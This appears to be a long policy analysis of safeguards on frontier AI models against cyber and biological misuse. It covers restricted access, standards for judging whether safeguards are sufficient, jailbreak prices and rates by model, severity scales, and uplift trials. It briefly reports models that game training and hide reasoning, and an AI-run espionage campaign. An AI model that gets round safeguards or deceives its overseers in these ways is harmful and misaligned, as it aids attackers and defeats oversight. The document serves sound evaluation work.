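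Lindner also concluded, too strongly, that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. The group had a member with contractor access, and its success does not show who else tried. White House officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos but have published no evidence. A government with a capable intelligence service could plausibly recruit someone at one of several hundred partner organizations, so vetting is a weak defense against such a government. It is much stronger against an ordinary criminal or an amateur, who would need to find an insider instead of experimenting with prompts at home.

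A leaked account may allow more damage than a jailbreak, but fewer people can use it. The intruder faces no misuse classifier until someone notices the breach, but the developer can then close the account. A universal jailbreak posted online may work for anyone until the developer repairs the safeguard. Quick detection could limit the damage from a leaked account in computer security, but in biology one long conversation might give a skilled attacker everything they lacked. For biology, the developer should therefore admit fewer people and check each person as well as their employer.

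Checking individuals is difficult. A bank or a hospital has a public history, but an independent researcher may have only an identity document and some published work, both of which an impostor can use. Confirming someone's identity also reveals little about their intentions. Vetting has to continue after admission because people change jobs and companies hire contractors. The developer sees the requests but may not know whether the partner has authorized the work, and the partner may not watch every session. They would need to compare records to catch an employee using an approved account against an unapproved target.

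### Who gets left out

The first organizations admitted to Glasswing were mostly among the largest in technology and finance. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access has given AI companies new power, because they help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also compete on access to models. CrowdStrike is in both Glasswing and Fairwind. A smaller rival in neither program would have worse tools, even if its engineers were just as good.

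Developers have a defensible reason to start with large firms. A repair to Windows, Firefox or a major cloud service protects millions of people who never use the model, and large firms are more likely to have staff who can handle thousands of reports. Flynn gives this as Google's reason for admitting core technology platforms early. The argument is strong for owners of widely used software but weaker for companies that will mainly use the model to improve a product they sell. Developers could reasonably ask those companies to share their findings.

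The entry rules exclude small organizations in another way. Fairwind partners can give access only to internal security teams, which a rural hospital may not have. Applicants also go through Google's cloud sales staff, which favors existing customers. When Google restricted an earlier security model in July, it had published no selection criteria, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). Applicants who do not know the criteria cannot tell whether a rejection was fair.

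Most small organizations probably need someone to fix their systems more than they need the model. Google says it has put $36 million into 35 "cyber clinics" that have given free help to more than 1,250 American hospitals, school districts and local utilities. Any Google Cloud customer can also use CodeMender, Google's tool for repairing code, with publicly available models. These options suit a hospital, but not an independent researcher who wants to test software that no large company cares about. Anthropic's decision to accept individuals serves that researcher better, as long as the company approves a reasonable share of individual applicants.

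Foreign defenders can also lose access because of US government decisions. Anthropic had invited organizations from more than 15 countries, but the US government at first restored Mythos 5 only to American ones. A hospital network in an allied country can therefore meet every security requirement and still lose the model. Governments would have to agree on which foreign organizations keep access in an emergency, because a developer cannot fix this through better vetting.

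Admitting more researchers and small firms makes a program fairer but raises the risk of leakage, because intruders have more accounts to steal and more identities to fake. Offering different levels of access reduces this conflict. An unaffiliated researcher could start by using a less capable model to confirm flaws and earn broader access over time, while a small group of closely monitored teams uses the strongest version. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved roughly toward this approach. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt think company programs remain too limited in scope and want the federal government to lead a larger effort.

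Restriction may also only delay the spread of these abilities. Just Security points out that Chinese companies have repeatedly matched leading American models within months, partly by distilling them. It expects the same with Mythos-level abilities, and sees the restricted programs as a way to give defenders a head start. On that view, a program should be judged by how many important systems its members repair before others catch up. This makes Lawfare's criticism that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete strategy for using the time a serious one.

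### Keeping the strongest models inside the companies

Some people inside the industry would restrict access much further. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. Mills's sources, who numbered more than two dozen, described one debate over whether to stop releasing future frontier models to the public and use them only internally, and another over whether to train new ones at all.

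One proposal would keep frontier models inside the leading AI companies and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. There is some precedent for the public gaining from a model it cannot use. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and anyone can read a proof. Similarly, a company could distribute security patches that its internal model had written.

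A ban on public access would largely solve the problem of consumer jailbreaks, since ordinary users would have no model to jailbreak. But it would do little about the employees' worries, which were mainly about controlling the models themselves. They described systems that game their training, hide their reasoning and might eventually deceive the people overseeing them. According to Mills, unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including an intrusion at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

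An Anthropic spokesperson made the same point to Axios: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of models. OpenAI's spokesperson said OpenAI had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Anthropic's reply is right, and it applies to misuse by people as well. Thousands of Google employees were using Argon before the public could, and some of Google's teams had the version without cyber guardrails. Attackers can steal employees' accounts too, and they may try to steal the model's weights. Keeping the strongest models internal would also leave a few companies with cyber abilities that nobody else could match or easily inspect. A company that keeps a model internal should accept at least the controls it demands of its partners, including individual logins, records of use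 and limits on which teams have access, and outside evaluators should check that it follows them.

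## How to judge whether safeguards are sufficient

Withdrawing a model, restricting it and repairing it while it stays deployed are all responses to a judgment that its safeguards are insufficient. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about whether safeguards were sufficient, and they had no shared definition of "sufficient" to settle the disagreement. Developers and testers use at least three definitions, and a model can meet one while failing another.

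### Three standards that can disagree

The simplest standard is that skilled testers have looked for a universal jailbreak and found none. Anthropic relied on this standard when it launched Fable 5. It focuses on the worst kind of failure, but a developer that pays for ten hours of testing is more likely to pass than one that pays for 1,000, so the standard means little unless it specifies the amount of testing and the skill of the testers. It also does not cover narrow jailbreaks, though a single answer from one could be enough to cause great harm.

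Under a price standard, safeguards are sufficient if an attacker would have to spend more than a set amount to get dangerous help reliably. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, estimated such prices for four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). A price standard lets outsiders compare companies and doesn't require any safeguard to be unbreakable. The right amount is hard to choose because it depends on the attacker. Anthropic expects people who could profit from cyberattacks to try hard to get around its safeguards. A price of $14,000 would be a minor expense for a gang hoping for a million-dollar ransom, but it might well stop an amateur working alone. The cost per attacker also falls quickly when people share jailbreaks. If one group spends $14,000 on a jailbreak and passes it to 999 others, the average cost is $14 per group.

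Under a market standard, safeguards are sufficient if the model's remaining risk is no greater than the risk from models that people can already use. Anthropic argued along these lines in June, and Google DeepMind's safety policy allows a similar comparison. But the standard becomes easier to meet as more capable models are released. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that two recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the shorter gap also held for Fable 5, open-weight models would match its abilities between October 2026 and January 2027. Safeguards that were too weak in June could then meet the standard without any improvement, even though the public would be in more danger than before.

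The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, called the choice of baseline an open question in its report *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). It also said that deciding how much risk to accept in return for a model's benefits requires public discussion.

The table applies the three standards to imagined models, with the price set at $10,000.

| Imagined model | No universal jailbreak found | Price of dangerous help above $10,000 | No riskier than models on the market |
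|---|---|---|---|
| A weak model that anyone can fully jailbreak for $50 | Fails | Fails | Passes, because attackers gain nothing new |
| A strong model with a $200 narrow jailbreak that reveals flaws no rival can find | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| A strong model with a universal jailbreak that costs $500,000 to find | Fails | Passes, as long as the finder keeps it secret | Unclear, because few attackers could afford it but they would get help no rival offers |

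On the public evidence, Fable 5 met the universal-jailbreak standard in June, and other models could reproduce the answers in the Amazon report. FAR.AI published its price for jailbreaking the model only in late July, after Anthropic had added the new classifier. The price standard is probably the most useful of the three for deciding on a withdrawal, because both sides can test the number. But it should also cover narrow jailbreaks with severe results, which FAR.AI's figures leave out.

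### What testers have found

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic reported that participants in an outside bounty program had spent more than 1,000 hours testing its cyber safeguards without producing a universal jailbreak. Outside testing organizations also failed to find one for long tasks in which the model works on its own, though Anthropic disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief initial test. That progress deserves at least as much weight as the bounty result, because experts made it in so little time.

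In Anthropic's tests with the classifiers running, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of simulated cyberattack tasks, but nobody was trying to evade the safeguards in those runs. An unnamed partner did try to evade them, sending single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection. Fable 5 complied with none of these requests, with or without any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

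Tests of single requests can mislead. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for the networking company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested leading closed models with both single messages and longer conversations. The two methods ranked the models differently and revealed different failures, so they concluded that success rates on single messages may not be enough to base security decisions on. Anthropic had partly anticipated this problem by running an automated attacker for up to 400 turns. Fable 5 resisted better than the company's earlier public models, but most of the tasks were simple. Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of the product as sold on more realistic tasks.

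In an independent comparison, FAR.AI researchers ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under identical conditions. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and estimated what an attacker using their tools would spend to find one. They found none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one, if any exists, would cost more than $14,000. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the estimate was less than $300. For Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's xAI, it was $58 for a jailbreak that worked in every domain tested and $24 for one that worked only on cyber requests.

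These prices are for an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, experts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also held some attacks back and warned that a good result does not certify a model as secure. The large gap between companies is more reliable than any one price, because all four models faced the same attacks. The gap is good evidence that Google and xAI could have protected those models much better with methods their competitors already used.

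Companies have since replaced several of these models, and a result for Fable 5 may not hold for Fable 5.1 or 5.2. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, has more recent figures for OpenAI and Google in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each figure is the chance that one jailbreak attempt, which may run over several messages, gets past a model's safeguards. For requests about chemical weapons, it was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both assessed in November 2026. Neon's figure for biological weapons was 6.2%.

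If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one break on the chemical test after about 12 attempts on Neon and about 50 on Astra. Astra is clearly harder to break, but a determined person would still make 50 attempts, so much depends on whether the developer notices the failed ones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring as one of the company's defenses, alongside safeguards that block answers, but a benchmark of single attempts cannot measure how well the monitoring works. A break also may not give the attacker enough correct information to build anything.

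The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts need to jailbreak a model, and they have succeeded with every system they tested. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, described a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to jailbreak two models for certain kinds of request. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations.

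That month, Davies (2025), the leader of the institute's attack team, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that help with biological misuse took five hours to obtain, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies concluded that the gains came from engineering work, so developers cannot expect more capable models to be safer by default.

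In February 2026 the institute published an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reports that the institute's team also got hacking advice from OpenAI's then-newest ChatGPT in only about six hours. The six-hour result is consistent with FAR.AI's good result for GPT-5.6 Sol, because automated tools and government specialists are different attackers, the models were probably different too, and some hacking advice is much less than a universal jailbreak. But anyone who sets a minimum price has to say whose time it covers, since six hours from an expert who charges $300 an hour comes to $1,800.

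Safeguards can also do well on all these tests by blocking almost everything, so the results should be read alongside the rate of false positives, or harmless requests that are blocked. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that gives models credit for answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity than before, partly because the company now lets the model look for vulnerabilities. That part of the improvement comes from a change in what Anthropic allows, and does not show that the classifier has become better at telling attackers from defenders.

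Even a small false alarm rate makes individual flags hard to interpret. Suppose 10 million sessions include 100 real attacks, and the classifiers flag 5% of all sessions, about the ceiling Anthropic reported for Fable 5 at launch. Even if the classifiers catch every attack, only one flag in 5,000 points to a real one. A developer that closed the account behind every flag would ban huge numbers of innocent customers. It has to look for repeated or unusual patterns instead, which gives attackers some room to experiment.

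### How little a clean test result proves

If testers spend over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than about one per 333 hours of effort. This assumes that they find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate. If that rate were three per 1,000 hours, they would still have about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours.

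The risk also depends on how many people can try to break the safeguards. Fable 5 reached hundreds of millions of people. If it had 300 million users and one in 100,000 spent an hour a month attacking the safeguards, they would spend 3,000 hours a month in total, three times as many as the bounty program. At the highest rate consistent with the test, they would find about nine universal jailbreaks a month. If the true rate were ten times lower, they would still have about a 59% chance of finding at least one in the first month.

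More testing lowers the upper limit, but slowly. Anthropic counted thousands of hours across all its testers. If testers spent 5,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, the upper limit would fall from nine a month to 1.8. To show with the same confidence that the chance of one or more in a month was below 10%, they would need about 85,000 such hours, which is more than 40 people working full time for a year. They would have to start again whenever the developer substantially changed the model or the classifiers.

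The number of attackers here is invented, and the calculation assumes that everyone achieves the same amount per hour. Paid experts probably achieve more per hour than curious users, and monitoring should stop some attackers early, so the danger may be well below the limit. But testers who share methods tend to try the same ideas, so 1,000 hours of testing covers less than it appears to. Serious attackers can also automate their work and build on one another's partial successes.

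A test that finds no universal jailbreak is better evidence that such jailbreaks are hard to find than that none exist. The developer of a widely used product also needs to show how quickly it notices a jailbreak and can repair the safeguard. Nine jailbreaks in a month that each last a day expose the model for at most nine days, while one that lasts three weeks exposes it for 21.

Repair times are harder to find than test results. Fable 5's time offline in June is a poor guide to them, because part of it was spent on negotiation and because withdrawing the model removed the usual pressure to avoid disrupting customers. Developers could provide better evidence by publishing, for each serious jailbreak, the dates on which they received the report, confirmed it and blocked the technique.

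Detection may also vary between customers. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic relaxed its 30-day retention rule so that eligible customers could use the model with no data retention until it could offer them a system that stores the records in cloud infrastructure they control. Anthropic describes the new system as state-of-the-art at preventing adversarial use. Until those customers have it, Anthropic has fewer records to search if someone misuses one of their accounts. That may be an acceptable risk with well-known businesses, but tests of the classifiers would not reveal it.

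### Why biology is easier to filter than cybersecurity

A developer can block a large part of biology without ruining its product. Most people never ask a chatbot about virology, and those who ask about a blood test or a symptom use different words from someone designing a molecule. Fable 5 remained useful for programming, finance and most other work while Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions. In the August update, Anthropic could allow everyday medical questions again without unblocking whole subjects such as toxicology.

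Computer security requests can't be separated by subject in this way, because programming is one of the main uses of these models and any program may contain flaws. An engineer and an attacker can submit the same code for review, and their requests differ only after the model has found the flaw, when the engineer asks for a repair and the attacker asks for an exploit. A classifier has almost no way to tell them apart until then, and by then the attacker may already have the most valuable part of the answer.

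After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published the categories its cyber classifiers were meant to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Simulated attacks on a client's systems, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to users it knows are legitimate |
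| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analyzing malware | Allow, and treat any block as a likely error |

The line between the two dual-use categories is especially hard to enforce. It depends partly on whether other models would miss a flaw, and a classifier cannot determine from the request how difficult the flaw is to find. It might be able to estimate the difficulty from the answer, but it would still need information about what every rival model can do. The line also moves each time a competitor's model improves. For other high-risk tasks, Anthropic wrote that legitimate and harmful uses differ in who is doing the work and under what authorization. A conversation seldom contains reliable evidence of either.

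Fable 5.1 has a simpler rule that lets users ask it to discover vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits. A classifier can recognize exploit code more easily than it can estimate how obscure a flaw is. However, an attacker can use the model to find a flaw and then develop the exploit elsewhere. Anthropic itself had pointed out in July that attackers can sometimes build exploits from a public vulnerability report or a security patch. But it argues that defenders gain more than attackers from knowing about flaws, and much of the security profession agrees. That is plausible where defenders install patches quickly, but much less so for the many systems that go unpatched for months.

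The change also affects what counts as a safeguard failure. In June the government forced Fable 5 offline over a technique that mainly got it to identify flaws. Three months later, Anthropic allowed some of that work by default. Both decisions could be right, because other models had improved and Anthropic's classifiers had changed. But a developer can lower its rate of safeguard failures by permitting more tasks. Evaluators should therefore test safeguards against a fixed list of dangerous tasks as well as the developer's own rules.

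The advantage in biology is also limited, because it comes mostly from developers being able to block more than they need to. For professional research, telling legitimate work from misuse is about as difficult as in computer security. In August, Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The UK institute's finding that safeguards against biological misuse took much longer to bypass may also reflect how much effort developers have put into that area. Still, a stricter standard is reasonable for biology, because developers can meet it with less disruption to most users and a single failure could do more lasting harm.

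### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Some jailbreaks will succeed, so developers and governments need a way to rank them by severity. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that Anthropic modeled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

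Reviewers score a finding on capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability, the four criteria Anthropic outlined in June. Under the draft's more exact rules, a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools gets CJS-0 without further scoring. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth. A technique gets the full score for discoverability if it is public, and zero if it took a trusted person months of specialist work to find and that person keeps it confidential.

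Reviewers then add up the scores and convert the total to a level, which they may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the model revealed a critical, previously unknown flaw in widely used software, or if the developer could not fix the jailbreak soon.

Two hypothetical findings show how the draft works. In one, a popular forum post explains how to make a model list common website flaws, all of which free scanning tools also detect. In the other, a researcher spends months on a technique that gets the model to find and exploit unknown flaws in many kinds of well-protected software, then reports the technique privately to the model's developer.

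| Scale | Public forum post | Researcher's private report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero | Highest score, because it speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | Not scored | High |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | High, if the technique works on the first try |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Zero |
| Likely level | CJS-0 | CJS-3 or above |

The draft treats these two cases sensibly. The forum post might attract headlines, but it doesn't help attackers. The private report deserves an urgent response, and if the technique leaked, its discoverability score would rise sharply even though the model had not changed.

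Adding the scores can give worse results in other cases. If each scale ran from 0 to 4, a public, easy and broadly useful trick that helps novices only slightly would total 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. The researcher's technique, with 4s for everything except a 0 for discoverability, would total 12. Reviewers could raise the technique's level, but the floor rule would stop them from lowering the trick's. Multiplying capability gain by breadth before considering the other scales would reduce this problem.

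Capability gain, like the market standard, is measured against a moving baseline. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, it would have been serious, but today the same output would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. A moving baseline makes sense for old flaws, but it also means that one company's weak safeguards can lower the score of another company's jailbreak.

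The scale would probably not have settled the dispute over Fable 5. Anthropic would have given the Amazon technique a low score for capability gain, while officials who believed that it unlocked Mythos-level abilities would have given it a high one. Both sides would at least have known which fact to test. The draft has no rule for who decides when reviewers disagree, and it covers only cybersecurity, so it could not be used to score a biological jailbreak.

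Other scoring systems can rank the same findings differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bounty program for AI flaws, describes a score from 0 to 10. The share of tested developers and models a technique affects determines 40% of the score, and the rest depends on how flexible the technique is and how dangerous its outputs are. A technique that affected one of five developers and one of ten models would score about 6.7, even with full marks for flexibility and danger, while one that worked on every model but got half marks for both would score 7. This is reasonable for rewarding research into weaknesses shared across the industry, but it is a poor way to decide whether one particular model should stay online.

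Anthropic called its July version an early draft. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style rating system in November. The system grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, an approach that closely resembles Anthropic's. The idea now has the backing of an industry association as well as one company and its partners, but it is still a proposal.

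### How outsiders judge the companies' evidence

The Frontier Model Forum's members have all published safety policies that treat advanced cyber threats as a key risk. But the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that setting thresholds and developing protections for those risks can be hard, and that firms must still work out which safeguards are sufficient.

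The nonprofit Future of Life Institute wrote in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the companies' policies "have weak teeth." Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller versions, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear rules about who decides. Without a numerical threshold, a company can call almost any test result sufficient. The institute rated Anthropic's policy as comparatively detailed and credited the company with committing to outside audits. The institute campaigns for stronger controls on AI, but readers can check its criticism about thresholds against the policies themselves.

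Evidence is harder to compare over time when the thresholds change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, lists an updated threshold for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. A company that revises a threshold, even for good reasons, should also report how the model would have done under the old one.

FAR.AI objected that companies had usually described their safeguards in their own terms, by comparing a new model with its predecessor. Such a comparison can show improvement without showing that the model is secure. FAR.AI instead proposes a minimum standard made up entirely of defenses that other developers already use. A developer whose model failed would have neglected known protections, though a model that passed could still be unsafe. Governments could adopt such a standard quickly, for example as a condition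 for buying a model, because they would not have to agree on how much risk is acceptable.

The evidence also depends on how companies receive reports of jailbreaks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises Anthropic's reporting program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 as unusually transparent. Anyone can take part without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish the finding once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and warn other companies that have the same weakness. Anthropic does not pay for these reports, however. The article calls for a similar channel for biological, chemical and other weapons. It attributes the difference to outside pressure, since the government had acted over Fable 5's cyber abilities. If that is right, researchers have a weaker way to report failures in safeguards against these weapons, even though such failures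 could kill more people than failures in cyber safeguards.

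## How much misuse a withdrawal would prevent

Taking a model offline prevents only the harm that attackers would have done with that model and could not do without it. For a given period, such as a month, a rough formula is:

*harm prevented* = *N* × *p* × *u* × *D* × (1 − *s*)

- *N* is the number of attempts, meaning people or groups who would try to use the model for a serious attack during that period. A project counts as one attempt however many messages it takes.
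- *p* is the share of attempts that pass the safeguards and get the help they need.
- *u* is the added chance of success, or how much that help raises the probability that the attack works.
- *D* is the average harm from a successful attack.
- *s* is the share of attackers who would find an equal substitute, meaning another AI model that helps them just as much.

Uplift is normally the help a model gives beyond everything else a person could use, including other AI models. Here *u* leaves out other models because *s* already accounts for them, and counting them twice would understate the benefit of a withdrawal. A next-best model that gives an attacker 70% as much help can count as 0.7 of a substitute.

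### Two worked examples

The table applies the formula to one month without a model whose safeguards have partly failed. All the figures are illustrative.

| Term | Cyberattacks | Biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts (*N*) | 2,000 | 1 |
| Share that pass the safeguards (*p*) | 10% | 10% |
| Added chance of success (*u*) | 5 percentage points | 0.01 percentage points |
| Harm per success (*D*) | $2 million | 1 million deaths |
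| Share with an equal substitute (*s*) | 80% | 50% |
| Harm prevented | $4 million | 5 expected deaths |

In the cyber example, the model helps 200 attackers, and ten of them succeed who would have failed without help. Their attacks would cause $20 million in damage, but eight of the ten would have succeeded with another model, so the withdrawal saves $4 million. In the biological example, the model adds a one in 100,000 chance of a million deaths, or ten expected deaths, and the withdrawal prevents five of those. If each death counts as a $10 million loss, the biological withdrawal is worth $50 million, over 12 times as much as the cyber one.

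Doubling any of the first four terms doubles the result, so the least certain terms matter most. For biology, the least certain term is the added chance of success. If that chance is one in a million instead of one in 10,000, the withdrawal prevents 0.05 expected deaths, and if it is one in 1,000, the withdrawal prevents 50. Changing the substitute share from 20% to 80% only lowers the result from eight expected deaths to two.

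For cyberattacks, the share of attackers who have an equal substitute matters much more. The withdrawal saves $10 million if that share is 50%, but only $400,000 if it is 98%. The average harm per successful attack is also uncertain because a few disasters could account for most of it. If one successful attack in 1,000 cost $10 billion, the average would rise from $2 million to about $12 million, and the withdrawal would save about $24 million.

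### How often people try

Few people seem to want a biological weapon. Adler (2025), who led work on dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, concedes this in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* but doubts that it is reassuring. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic noted that terrorists had used chemical and biological weapons only rarely and with limited casualties. The company still prioritizes pathogens that could cause a pandemic, because the expected harm is large even if attempts are rare. Neither source estimates the number of attempts, and an estimate of one a month may well be too high.

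The lack of a major attack so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. In October 2026, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* still treated such an attack as a future event and made nine testable predictions about how it might happen. But at the rate in the biological example, the expected wait for one successful attack would be thousands of years, so a few years without one would be unsurprising.

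Attempted cyberattacks are much more common. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that in late 2025 Anthropic disclosed the first documented large-scale espionage campaign run mostly by AI. The attackers had Claude break complex attacks into smaller parts, and it automated 80–90% of their operations. The paper also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgment that the evidence of real-world harm from AI is strongest in cybersecurity.

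The 80–90% figure measures how much work the attackers saved, and they might have broken into the same targets with more staff. Automation may have increased the number of attempts more than each one's chance of success. The attackers used Claude, a commercial model with safeguards, when they could have downloaded an open-weight model, so they probably thought Claude was better or more convenient. But that was a year ago, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since.

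### What trials show about biological uplift

The research organization Active Site ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with dual-use laboratory work (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was an adeno-associated virus, a kind used in gene therapy. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

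Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

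So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but it is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not help novices enormously in the laboratory. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Tests of knowledge had suggested a much larger effect. In a post about the trial for METR (2026), one of its researchers wrote that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. AI also helps novices greatly with work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, giving them up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, and they beat experts who had only the internet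 on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so people who learn to use them well might gain even more.

In Anthropic's own trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the results. People with only the internet scored 25%, while people using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. That ratio was just below the 2.8-fold threshold at which Anthropic would require stronger safeguards. Every plan contained errors serious enough to make it fail. Most earlier studies found smaller effects. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several with no significant uplift, including a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts. It also lists a laboratory pilot in which the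 AI group did somewhat better, but with only ten people the pilot was too small to be conclusive.

The results are consistent if AI greatly improves people's plans but only slightly improves their hands-on laboratory work. That would make laboratory work the main barrier for novices. However, the three largest effects and the laboratory trial all come from 2025 models, and Fable 5 is a year newer. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 put the model below the threshold for helping to make novel weapons, but with less confidence than for earlier models.

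These trials report ratios, but the formula uses an absolute increase. Suppose a group of novices has a one in 10,000 chance of making a usable weapon with the internet alone. A 1.4-fold improvement adds four in 100,000, and a fivefold improvement adds four in 10,000. For an expert team that starts with a 5% chance, a 1.4-fold improvement adds two percentage points, which is 500 times what the same improvement adds for the novices. A few experts could therefore account for most of the danger, and trials of novices provide little evidence about them.

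In a test by Anthropic, people with doctorates used Claude Opus 4.6 to work out a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Their protocols averaged 5.6 critical failures, well above the 1.8 that Anthropic had decided beforehand would be enough to rule out the more serious level of danger. This was reassuring about Opus 4.6 in February, but much less so about the more capable models that followed.

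A large gain for novices would not raise the overall risk by the same factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of the Active Site trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The smaller increase is plausible because accidents and skilled attackers also contribute to the risk. A doubling would still be alarming, since the baseline may be far from negligible.

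The effect of a short withdrawal also depends on how long an attacker needs the model. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Such a person could wait out a three-week withdrawal and then continue, unless the repaired safeguards stopped them. Keeping the model online during the repair would have given them three more weeks of help, which might not have been enough. A short withdrawal prevents much more if an attacker can get a complete plan in one session, which Anthropic says it cannot confidently rule out.

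### What the strongest models add to a cyberattack

The best evidence on cyber uplift comes from government tests of models working alone. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US testing center CAISI, compared four models on two benchmarks, with the separate safeguards on the American models switched off. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measures how far the model gets toward a working exploit. CTF-Archive is a collection of difficult hacking puzzles.

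| Model | Who can use it | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Approved organizations | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | The public, with safeguards | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The public, with safeguards | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone who downloads it | 21.4% | 39.3% |

The size of a model's lead depends on the task. Mythos Preview had a clear lead at building exploits but came second to GPT-5.5 on the puzzles. An attacker who needed the skills the puzzles tested would have lost nothing by using GPT-5.5, provided they could get past its safeguards.

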